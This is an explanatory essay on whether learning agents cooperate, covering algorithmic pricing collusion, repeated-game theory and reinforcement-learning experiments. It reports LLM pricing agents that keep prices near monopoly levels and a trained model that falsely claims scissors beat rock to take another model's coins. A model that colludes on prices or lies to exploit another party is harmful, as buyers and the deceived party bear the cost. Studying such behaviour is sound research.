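When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to *raise* its price, the rival lowered its own in 960 pairs, and the sellers then returned to their earlier pricing. In 914 pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices or cycle of prices from every possible starting point, so the sellers would have returned after any disturbance. A policy may punish every departure from an agreed price, including an increase, so these results alone don't rule out deterrence. Stronger evidence against deterrence is that sellers could profit from defecting. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, in line with what Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best possible response to the rival's fixed policy, which might involve many cuts, raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

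Two further tests support the same conclusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched the trained sellers with a program that cooperates until the first price cut and then charges the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers undercut it. When the researchers paired sellers from separate training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They conclude that prices stayed high because the sellers had stopped exploring and never tried the profitable deviations. When sellers were trained to Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell but was still 10.4%, though this check covered only five pairs.

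Other algorithms can keep prices high without being able to retaliate. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran two copies of UCB, an algorithm that picks options that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. UCB learns only from its own profits, so it can't base its price on the rival's last price. The two copies still kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price, while most other standard algorithms in that market moved close to the competitive price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learners don't collude if they explore enough, and that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

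Agents may still learn to retaliate. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) regard retaliation consistent with a subgame-perfect equilibrium as a stronger form of cooperation than high prices among agents without memory, and they prove that Q-learners can reach it under certain conditions. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that in some runs, more advanced algorithms learned high prices that were mutual best responses. These algorithms also learned much faster than Q-learning, which needed about a million steps, or 114 years at one price change an hour.

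The evidence therefore supports high prices more firmly than it supports learned punishment. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that prices above the competitive level don't always amount to collusion in the strict sense. Buyers pay the same high price whether or not sellers have learned to punish price cuts, but the remedy may differ. A new competitor or a retrained program can disrupt high prices that depend on two policies happening to fit together, at least until the sellers learn to coordinate again. If each seller has learned to punish price cuts, its policy may also work against new rivals.

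### Evidence from petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether pricing software has raised prices in real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, most of which occurred around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt it may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

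In a 2021 version of their study, Assad and colleagues reported that margins (price minus costs) rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with competitors. This makes it less likely that the software simply helped each station set prices more efficiently, since a local monopolist should have benefited from that too. In a 2020 version, they found that margins in markets with two stations didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

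One would expect that pattern if the programs had softened competition with each other. But the study infers adoption from prices and doesn't observe how the software works, so it can't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts, learned high prices in some other way, or followed rules people had written.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need a long training period in the market, which removes one practical obstacle to algorithmic collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 rounds, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with the competitor.

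Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both versions but were higher under the first, which brought the sellers' joint profit close to that of a monopolist. In a later version of the paper, the researchers found the same result with the newer GPT-5.2.

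To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Across 3,024 trials, the agents' next prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The replacement also deleted other notes, which may also have affected prices, but the opposite effects suggest that concern about price wars helps to keep prices high.

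Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how far this depends on the sellers being alike. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over different periods. Prices rose above the competitive level as follows:

| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
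| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient models of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient model and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Under premise 3, cooperation requires patience, and in this market patience harms buyers. A designer who made these agents more patient to help them cooperate would raise prices. Having more sellers, or sellers that differed from one another, mostly reduced the harm, although three sellers charged more than two.

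How a firm deploys a model also matters. Bichler and colleagues studied a market in which all buyers choose the cheaper of two identical products. In one set-up, a language model chose a price every round after seeing the full price history, including its rival's prices. When two such agents competed, buyers kept 15% of the surplus, the total benefit from trade that buyers and sellers divide between them. In another set-up, the model saw only a summary of its own results and updated its pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds. Buyers then kept 95%.

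The total surplus in this market is fixed, so high prices move money from buyers to sellers without changing the sum of returns. Which prices are fairer can depend on who counts as an agent. If the surplus is 100 and the two sellers share their part equally, high prices give each seller 42.5 and the buyers 15, while low prices give each seller 2.5 and the buyers 95. If the buyers count as a single agent, the high prices are better by both the product of the agents' returns and the return of the worst-off agent. If there are 100 equal buyers and each counts separately, the low prices are better by both measures.

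When products differ and buyers can decline to buy, high prices also reduce total welfare. Bichler and colleagues found that, in this setting, agents with the full price history lost 12.9% of the welfare available at the competitive equilibrium, compared with 0.8% for agents that worked from summaries and updated every 50 rounds.

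## When patience makes cooperation an equilibrium

According to premise 3, cooperation is an equilibrium if agents meet again and are patient enough. For the repeated donation game, we can calculate how patient they must be. Suppose two players play the game in every round, see each other's moves, and share a discount factor γ. It is an equilibrium at any γ for both to always defect, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with a partner who will defect anyway. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if a player who defects now loses something later.

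### Three policies that punish defection

Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If both players follow it, A gets 2 in every round by cooperating. If A defects, it gets 3 once and then 0 forever, because B never cooperates again. Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3, which means γ ≥ 1/3.

For any benefit b and cost c, grim trigger sustains cooperation when γ ≥ c/b. If A defects one round later instead of now, it gives up c now but gains b in the next round, because B is still cooperating. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if γb ≥ c. The threat to defect forever is also credible, because defecting is each player's best response once it expects the other to defect forever. This makes grim trigger a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If γ is the probability of another round, a γ of 1/3 means the game lasts only 1.5 rounds on average.

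If both players have a γ below 1/3, no threat can support any cooperation. A player who cooperates gives up 1, and only the partner's later cooperation can make up for it. One act of cooperation in the next round is worth only 3γ, which is less than 1, so the partner would have to cooperate more than the player did. The partner would then need even more cooperation in return, and so on without limit, which is impossible because each player can cooperate at most once per round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes the same abrupt change in a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. Below a discount factor of 1/2 the players can only defect, and at 1/2 permanent cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

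Win-stay, lose-shift punishes defection more briefly. A player repeats its last move if it got 2 or 3 and switches if it got 0 or −1. In the donation game, this means the player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. If A defects once, both players defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. A gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so cooperating is at least as good if 2γ ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1/2. In general, the threshold is c/(b − c).

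The punishment is credible here too. After the players make different moves, B will defect, so A would lose 1 by cooperating and also delay the return to mutual cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues prove that win-stay, lose-shift is subgame perfect in any prisoner's dilemma if γ is at least (T − R)/(R − P). In the version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this ratio is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Grim trigger only requires γ to be at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 in that game.

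Cooperation requires less patience when punishments are longer. If both players defect for n rounds after a defection and then cooperate again, cooperation is an equilibrium when 2(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ) ≥ 1. The minimum γ is 0.5 for one round of punishment, about 0.37 for two, and approaches 1/3 as n grows.

Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The table compares what A receives if it always cooperates with what it receives if it defects once and then returns to the shared policy.

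| Policy of both players | A always cooperates | A defects once | Lowest γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 3, 0, 0, 0, … | 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 3, 0, 2, 2, … | 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 3, −1, 3, −1, … | 1/3 |

Against tit-for-tat, each act of cooperation lowers a player's reward by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, whatever happened before. Cooperating is therefore always worthwhile if γ is above 1/3 and never worthwhile if it is below. Two players who follow tit-for-tat always cooperate with each other, so tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium when γ is at least 1/3.

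But the same calculation shows that the threat isn't credible. Suppose B has just defected by accident and γ is 0.9. If A retaliates and both continue with tit-for-tat, A gets 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, for a discounted total of about 11. If A forgives B and cooperates, both keep cooperating and A's total is 20. So a self-interested A would not retaliate. Tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only when γ is exactly 1/3, where A is indifferent between retaliating and forgiving. Geng and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that the advantage of cooperating over defecting is the same after every possible previous round, so no single γ can justify cooperating after some rounds and defecting after others.

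### The folk theorem

The folk theorem generalises these results to other games and outcomes. It got its name because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. To state it, we need two definitions. A player's average payoff is its return multiplied by 1 − γ, so a player that gets 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can force on it in one round when it responds as well as it can. In the donation game this is 0, because a player whose partner defects can defect too.

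The theorem, as Fudenberg and Maskin state it, applies to any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by some mixture of joint actions and that gives everyone more than their minimax payoff. If the players are patient enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs. The basic version assumes that everyone observes all past actions and that the players can coordinate on a public random signal, such as a coin toss. Without that signal, they can get close to the same averages by taking turns.

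The proof uses a threat like grim trigger. All players follow the agreed pattern, but if one deviates, the others hold it to its minimax payoff forever. The deviator gains a limited amount once and loses something in every later round, so its total discounted loss exceeds its gain when γ is close enough to 1.

This threat may not be credible, because holding someone to their minimax payoff can hurt those who do it. The economist James Friedman avoided the problem in 1971 by having the players return to an equilibrium of the single-round game after any deviation. If that equilibrium gives a player e, the agreed pattern gives it v in every round, and its best deviation gives it d, then cooperation requires

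v ≥ (1 − γ)d + γe, which means γ ≥ (d − v)/(d − e).

In the donation game, this threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), which is again 1/3. Friedman's method supports only outcomes that are better for everyone than some single-round equilibrium. In the donation game, this is no stricter than requiring that each player get more than their minimax payoff, because mutual defection gives both players exactly that payoff.

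Fudenberg and Maskin extended the credible version to the remaining outcomes. In one of their examples, a player who punishes loses 2 per round while its victim gets 0. Without discounting, one could threaten a reluctant punisher with a longer punishment, threaten whoever had to carry that out with a still longer one, and so on. With discounting this fails, because even an endless punishment has limited weight. For two players, they solved the problem by having the players hold each other to their minimax payoffs for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the agreed pattern. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again. A player who refuses to punish therefore gets at most its minimax payoff in that round and only delays the return to cooperation.

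With three or more players, the others punish the deviator for a while and then receive a small permanent bonus for doing so. This requires that the punishers can be rewarded without also rewarding the deviator, which Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee with a condition called full dimensionality. The condition fails if three players each choose one of two options and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, but they also get 0 and can't receive a separate bonus. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game gives an average payoff below 1/4, which the players get by choosing at random. They can still get 1 each by always matching, so the failure rules out only bad outcomes.

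The folk theorem strongly supports premise 3 as a claim about what is possible. But it covers a cooperative outcome only if every agent gets more than its minimax payoff. In *Clean Up*, for example, the agents would have to share the cleaning so that each earns something. The theorem also covers outcomes that few people would call cooperative. In the donation game, patient players can have an equilibrium in which A cooperates every second round and B cooperates every round, with average payoffs of 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B. They can also have one in which they hardly cooperate at all. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium agents will reach.

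### Games whose state changes

Most environments in multi-agent learning are Markov games rather than repeated games. Dutta (1995) proved a version of the folk theorem for them in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*. This is a substantial addition because players in a Markov game have more ways to profit from deviating. A defector in a repeated game changes only the current payoffs and what the others remember, but in a Markov game it can also move the game into a state that favours it or makes punishment harder.

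The extension needs a condition that stops such moves from having lasting effects. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, call a game irreducible if no single player can keep it from reaching any given state. The current state then has little influence on the distant future. As γ approaches 1, the payoffs that players can reach or force on each other stop depending on the starting state. A very patient player has little to gain from a temporarily favourable state, so the other players can deter that player much as they would in a repeated game.

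This guarantee no longer holds if a player can permanently change the state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any single-round game is also the first step of a Markov game that then moves to a second state and stays there. Suppose the players play a donation game once and then get 0 forever. They will defect even if γ is 0.999, because their actions don't affect their later rewards.

Permanent damage doesn't always prevent cooperation, though. Suppose two harvesters share the pond of 20 fish and each takes half a fish per step. A harvester that takes almost everything at once gets about 20, while one that keeps to the steady catch gets 0.5/(1 − γ). Sharing is an equilibrium if γ is at least about 0.975, because losing the pond is itself the punishment. The lone harvester needed only 0.95, so preserving the pond takes more patience when it is shared.

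A high γ can also make an agent seem more patient than it is. Suppose an agent's rewards lose 10% of their weight for each second of delay. If it acts once per second, its γ is 0.9. If it acts ten times per second, its γ is about 0.99, but it looks no further ahead in real time. More frequent moves let the others respond sooner to a defection, but the agent still gives little weight to rewards that come after a slow change in the environment. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) study this case, in which steps become shorter while the rates of discounting and state change stay fixed. They prove a folk theorem for it, but only after redefining which payoffs are feasible and which ones players would accept.

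### A known last round

If the players know when the donation game will end, both defect in every round. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten rounds. In round 10, cooperating can't earn them anything later, so both defect whatever happened before. In round 9, they know that both will defect in round 10, so cooperating can't earn them anything later either, and both defect. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and every earlier round. Reasoning from the last round back to the first is called backward induction.

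If both players know which round is last, neither patience nor a longer game makes them cooperate. They defect in every round even if they will meet 100 times. But if the game continues after each round with probability 1/2, they can cooperate with grim trigger, although they will meet only twice on average. They can do so because there is always a good enough chance of another round. This matters for experiment design, because if every episode has the same length, an agent that can count steps has a reason to defect at the end. An agent that sees only the previous round can't tell which round is last.

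The argument depends on the single-round game having only one equilibrium. If it has several, as in the stag hunt, players can influence earlier behaviour by threatening to settle on a worse equilibrium in the final rounds.

It also depends on each player being certain about the other's motives. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a small doubt can restore cooperation in a long finite game. Suppose that, with probability p, a player's partner is not self-interested but committed to grim trigger, and ignore discounting. With n rounds left and no defection so far, a self-interested player who defects gets at most 3 in total, because defection follows for the rest of the game. If it instead cooperates until someone defects, it gets 2n if the partner is committed. If the partner isn't, the worst case is that it loses 1 once. Cooperating is therefore better if

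2np − (1 − p) > 3.

With p = 0.01, this holds whenever at least 200 rounds remain. A game of 10,000 rounds then has an equilibrium in which self-interested players cooperate for at least the first 9,800. But the result depends on which kind of unusual partner the players think they might face. Fudenberg and Maskin show that different kinds can support different outcomes, including any that the folk theorem allows in the infinite game.

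### Mistakes and hidden moves

The thresholds so far are for agents that never defect by accident, but learning agents often do when they explore. Geng and colleagues calculated how this changes the thresholds for agents that remember only the previous round. In their model, an agent picks one of its two moves at random with probability ε, so it makes the wrong move with probability ε/2.

Win-stay, lose-shift then needs γ > c/((1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)). If ε is 0.1, the threshold in the donation game rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. If ε is above about 0.23, no γ is high enough. Random moves weaken the incentive to cooperate because the partner's next move depends less on what the agent just did.

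A different weakness of grim trigger is that a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. When ε is 0.1, both players make the intended move in about 90% of rounds, so cooperation lasts about ten rounds on average. Under win-stay, lose-shift, players usually return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake.

An agent with one round of memory can only approximate grim trigger, by cooperating after mutual cooperation and defecting otherwise. Geng and colleagues found that this policy is an equilibrium only within a middle range of γ, which is about 0.39 to 0.97 in the donation game with ε = 0.1. Very patient agents abandon the punishment. If A cooperates while B is punishing it, B may cooperate by accident in the same round, which restores mutual cooperation. An agent with a γ of 0.99 will give up 1 unit of reward for that chance, so its threat to keep defecting isn't credible.

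Players may also be unable to see each other's moves. Suppose their rewards are too noisy to reveal a single defection, and they rely on a public report that exposes each defection with probability q and never accuses anyone wrongly. Both defect forever after an exposure. A player who keeps defecting until the report exposes it has a return of 3/(1 − γ(1 − q)), so cooperation requires

2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3/(1 − γ(1 − q)), which means γ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q).

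The threshold is 1/3 if exposure is certain, 1/2 if half of all defections come to light, and 0.83 if only a tenth do.

If the public signal can wrongly indicate that a cooperator defected, grim trigger will eventually end cooperation even when nobody has defected. Fudenberg and Yamamoto prove that the folk theorem still holds for irreducible Markov games with imperfect public signals, provided that each player's possible moves lead to different signal probabilities and that the signals make it possible to distinguish one player's deviation from another's. The players can then shift future reward from the likely defector to the others, so a false alarm doesn't have to reduce everyone's reward. When two players each have two moves, three possible signals are almost always enough.

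### Unequal patience

If the players have different discount factors, cooperation in every round requires both to meet the threshold. Suppose A has a γ of 0.9 and B has a γ of 0.3. B values permanent cooperation at 2/0.7, or about 2.86, so it prefers to defect and get 3.

A patient player can make up for its partner's impatience by accepting a worse deal. Suppose A cooperates in every round but B only in every second round, and both defect forever if either breaks this pattern. When it is B's turn to cooperate, B expects 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on, which is worth about 3.19 to it. Defecting would get it only 3, so it cooperates. In the same round, A expects 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, worth about 5.8 to it, and would get only 3 by defecting. In rounds when B defects, A expects the same pattern starting with −1, worth about 4.2, and would get 0 by defecting. A therefore always cooperates, and the pattern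 is an equilibrium. A averages 0.5 per round and B averages 2.5. B's impatience has improved its share, because A can't credibly demand more from it.

If B's γ is below 1/4, no such deal is possible. Even if A promised to cooperate forever in return for B cooperating once, B would value that promise at 3γ/(1 − γ), which is less than the reward of 1 that B would give up by cooperating. B would then cooperate only for some other reason, such as a contract that penalises defection.

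### Reputation among strangers

In a large population, a defector may never meet the same partner again. If its next partner knows nothing about it, each meeting is in effect a single donation game, so patience doesn't help sustain cooperation. Reputation can replace a shared history. Geng and colleagues model a population in which each agent has a good or bad reputation. An agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good.

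The simplest rule for assigning reputations, called image scoring, makes an agent's reputation good if it cooperated in its last meeting and bad if it defected. Suppose everyone cooperates with partners who appear good and defects against those who appear bad. An agent that defects against a good partner saves c now. In its next meeting, its partner sees the bad reputation with probability q and then withholds b. Cooperating is therefore better if

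γqb > c, or γq > c/b.

In the donation game, cooperation is an equilibrium only if γq exceeds 1/3, where γ is the discount factor and q is the fraction of reputations that agents see. If agents see half of all reputations, γ must be above 2/3. If they see a third or fewer, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Seeing fewer reputations has the same effect as heavier discounting because both reduce the weight an agent gives to the future loss from defecting.

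But this formula holds only because Geng and colleagues required agents to defect against bad partners and let them choose only how to treat good ones. Image scoring has the same weakness as tit-for-tat. An agent that punishes a bad partner gets a bad reputation, so it loses γqb in the next meeting. If that loss is large enough to deter agents from defecting against good partners, it also deters them from punishing bad ones.

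More sophisticated rules solve this by making an agent's reputation depend on whom it defected against. Geng and colleagues examined the "leading eight", rules under which a good agent keeps its good reputation when it defects against a bad partner. They found that when agents see reputations perfectly, all eight support cooperation if γ > c/b. This is the same threshold as for grim trigger, although the agents don't have to meet the same partner twice.

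### When defection damages the environment

An agent can also have a reason to cooperate if defection degrades the environment. In a model by Geng and colleagues, the benefit of cooperation is b₁ in a productive state and a smaller b₂ in a degraded one. The next round takes place in the productive state if both players cooperate and in the degraded state if either defects.

Suppose b₁ = 3, b₂ = 1.5 and c = 1, and B always cooperates. If A cooperates in the productive state, it gets 2, 2, 2 and so on. If it defects once, it gets 3, then 0.5 in the degraded state, then 2 again. A gains 1 now and loses 1.5 in the next round. In the degraded state the comparison is between 0.5, 2, 2 and 1.5, 0.5, 2, so A again gains 1 now and loses 1.5 later. Unconditional cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

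γ(b₁ − b₂) > c, which here means γ > 2/3.

In the ordinary repeated game, unconditional cooperation is never an equilibrium, because each player could defect without consequences. Here defection degrades the environment, which reduces the defector's later reward even if the other player keeps cooperating. The discount factor must be higher than for grim trigger, because a defector loses only half of the next round's benefit. If the agents cooperate in the productive state but defect in the degraded one, they lose all later benefits after a single defection, and the threshold falls to c/b₁, or 1/3. Like grim trigger, that policy recovers poorly from mistakes.

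In larger groups, each member has less influence on the environment. Geng and colleagues study groups of k agents who can each contribute c to a common pool, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all k. A contributor gets back rc/k from its own contribution, so it loses by contributing whenever k is larger than r. The multiplier is r₁ in the productive state and r₂ in the degraded one. The probability that a productive environment degrades equals the fraction of members who defect, and a degraded environment recovers only if everyone contributes.

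Suppose everyone else always contributes and the environment is productive. A single defector saves c(1 − r₁/k) now. It also causes a 1/k chance that the next round takes place in the degraded state, where each member gets c(r₁ − r₂) less. Contributing is better if

1 − r₁/k < γ(r₁ − r₂)/k, which means k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂).

Contributing must also be worthwhile in the degraded state. There, a single defector always prevents recovery, so it loses γc(r₁ − r₂) and saves less than c. Geng and colleagues therefore add the condition that γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1, which is enough for groups of any size.

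With r₁ = 3, r₂ = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the second condition holds because 0.9 × 1.5 is 1.35, and k must be below 4.35, so groups of up to four qualify. In a group of four, a defector in the productive state saves 0.25 and expects to lose about 0.34. In a group of five, it saves 0.4 and expects to lose only 0.27. More patience wouldn't help a group of five, because the limit on k stays below 4.5 for any γ below 1. In groups of three or fewer, a contributor in the productive state gets its payment back at once, so four is the only size at which patience resolves a dilemma in that state.

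Larger groups can cooperate if they use a harsher threat. Suppose the members contribute only while the environment is productive and never contribute again once it degrades. A defector then risks every future reward, worth 18 at γ = 0.9, and the limit rises to k < 21. But once the environment has degraded, nobody has a reason to start contributing alone, and all 20 members would have to contribute in the same round to restore it. A single accidental defection could therefore end cooperation for good.

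## Which equilibrium independent learners reach

According to premise 4, agents that learn from reward reach a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. The folk theorem does not support this, because it allows almost any division of the gains, and permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every discount factor γ. Something other than patience must therefore determine which equilibrium learners reach.

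The simplest case is the independent learner, an agent that learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Ordinary Q-learning and policy-gradient methods produce independent learners.

### Risk dominance

Whether cooperation is worth trying depends on how likely the partner is to reciprocate. Suppose each player in the repeated donation game chooses between only two policies, grim trigger and permanent defection. A's return is then:

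| | B follows grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows grim trigger** | 2/(1 − γ) | −1 |
| **A always defects** | 3 | 0 |

If γ is above 1/3, each policy is the best response to itself, so the choice between them is a stag hunt. If A believes that B will follow grim trigger with probability q, grim trigger is better for A when

2q/(1 − γ) − (1 − q) > 3q, which means q > (1 − γ)/(2γ).

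At γ = 0.34, A cooperates only if it is at least 97% sure that B will too. This threshold falls to 50% at γ = 0.5 and 6% at γ = 0.9.

Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. In the donation game this requires a γ of at least 1/2, or 2c/(b + c) in general. If γ is between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who considers both policies equally likely should defect.

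### Experiments with people

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested whether people learn to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. Each of 266 students played between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, changing partners at random after each one. After every round, the game continued with a fixed probability of either 0.5 or 0.75. The researchers also varied the reward for mutual cooperation, which gave six versions of the game. Cooperation was not an equilibrium in one version, an equilibrium but not risk dominant in two, and a risk-dominant equilibrium in three.

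When defection was the only equilibrium, cooperation fell to a low level as the students gained experience. When cooperation was also an equilibrium, it sometimes stayed low. In the versions where cooperation was risk dominant, its rate rose on average but fell in several sessions. Cooperation became common only when the reward for cooperating and the chance of another round were high enough.

Dal Bó and Fréchette also report that Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo earlier found that how often people cooperate depends on what a lone cooperator gets. That payoff affects how risky cooperation is when the partner's policy is unknown, even though it doesn't affect whether grim trigger is an equilibrium, because a player who follows grim trigger never expects to cooperate alone.

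Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. They fitted a statistical model that predicts how often people cooperate in the first round, and applied it to a game whose payoffs are equivalent to those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The model's estimates were:

| Probability of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
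|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time and take little account of the chance of meeting again. With experience, people cooperate less when cooperation isn't an equilibrium and more when it is well above the risk-dominance threshold. At the threshold, 0.5, the estimated cooperation rate hardly changes. Participants in experiments in the 1970s and 1980s played just one repeated game under each set of conditions, which may explain why those experiments found only a weak effect of repetition.

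Experiments with people don't cleanly test premise 4, because people may care about their partner or bring habits from outside the laboratory. But the experiments show that experienced players can fail to reach a cooperative equilibrium when one exists.

### Language models that learn to defect

In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* cites their work as evidence that small neural networks trained by ordinary methods tend to always defect. Leibo and colleagues' agents in Gathering were also independent learners, and they fired at each other more often as apples grew scarce.

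Language models might do better, because they have learned from human writing and start with some tendency to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports a test of this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model played against itself for ten rounds in three games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers labelled the moves A and B and didn't name the game, so that the models couldn't simply recall what they had read about it.
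- **Split without communication.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents know all the values. They propose at the same time how many of each item to keep. If they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins. Each secretly receives rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The agents exchange one message each before they propose a split, and then see each other's hands.

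In both splitting games, an agent always gets at least as much in the current round by asking for everything. But the agents do better over time if each item goes to whoever values it more, since the values change from round to round. The average reward per agent per round is:

| Game | Both agents are greedy | Both agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 |
| Split without communication | 82.5 | 127.5 |
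| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 |

The researchers trained the models with a policy-gradient method that rewarded each agent only for its own results. Every model family ended near the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all models started above that level and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better before they fell to the greedy payoff, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents learned to tell the truth about their hands but still ask for all the coins.

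Lack of skill doesn't explain this, because agents trained with the same method on the pair's total reward averaged 49.9 out of a possible 50 in Trust-and-Split. Having agents play against older versions of themselves as well as the current one didn't help either. With that change alone, they still averaged exactly 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The researchers also trained a Qwen model against a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which didn't learn during the experiment and used little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit the larger model. In some games it falsely stated that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up the coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced similar results. One would expect a self-interested learner to exploit a partner that cooperates without retaliating.

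These results are strong evidence against premise 4 as a general claim, but two features of the experiment made cooperation harder to learn. First, every game lasted ten rounds, which gives agents that learn when the game ends a reason to defect throughout. The researchers say that random game lengths made no difference in their training, so the fixed length may not have mattered much.

The other is the choice of payoffs, which rules out win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1. The models therefore could not settle on the policy that simpler learners most often find.

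### Q-learners that leave defection

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can start from permanent defection and learn win-stay, lose-shift. In their model, each agent remembers only the previous round, so its table of Q-values has eight entries, one for each move after each of the four possible outcomes. The agents learn by self-play, with both players choosing their moves from the same table.

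The proof has three phases, which one can follow in the donation game with γ = 0.6, a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration. Suppose the previous round was mutual defection and the table starts with these estimates:

| Previous round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 1 | 2 |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 4 |

After any other round, defecting also has the higher estimate, so the agents begin by always defecting.

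**From permanent defection to alternation.** Both agents defect and get 0. Each update multiplies an agent's estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection by 0.96, because the agent receives nothing now and discounts what it expects later. After 17 rounds this estimate has fallen from 2 to just below 1. Cooperating, which the agents haven't tried yet, now looks better, so both switch to it.

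**From alternation to cooperation.** The agents now alternate between cooperating after mutual defection, which gets them 2, and defecting after mutual cooperation, which gets them 0. The estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 4 towards 1.875, its true value if the agents keep alternating. After eight rounds it drops below 3, the estimated value of cooperating, so the agents stop defecting after mutual cooperation.

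**Staying with cooperation.** The agents now play win-stay, lose-shift: they cooperate if their last moves matched and defect if they differed. Each gets 2 per round, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 3 towards 5, the return from cooperating forever.

The theorem depends on optimistic starting values. In this example, the value of cooperating after mutual defection must start between 0 and 1.875. If it started below 0, the agents would never try cooperating, because the value of defecting never falls below 0. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start above the value of defecting after mutual defection, and between 1.875 and 5. If it started below 1.875, the agents would alternate forever and average 1 per round.

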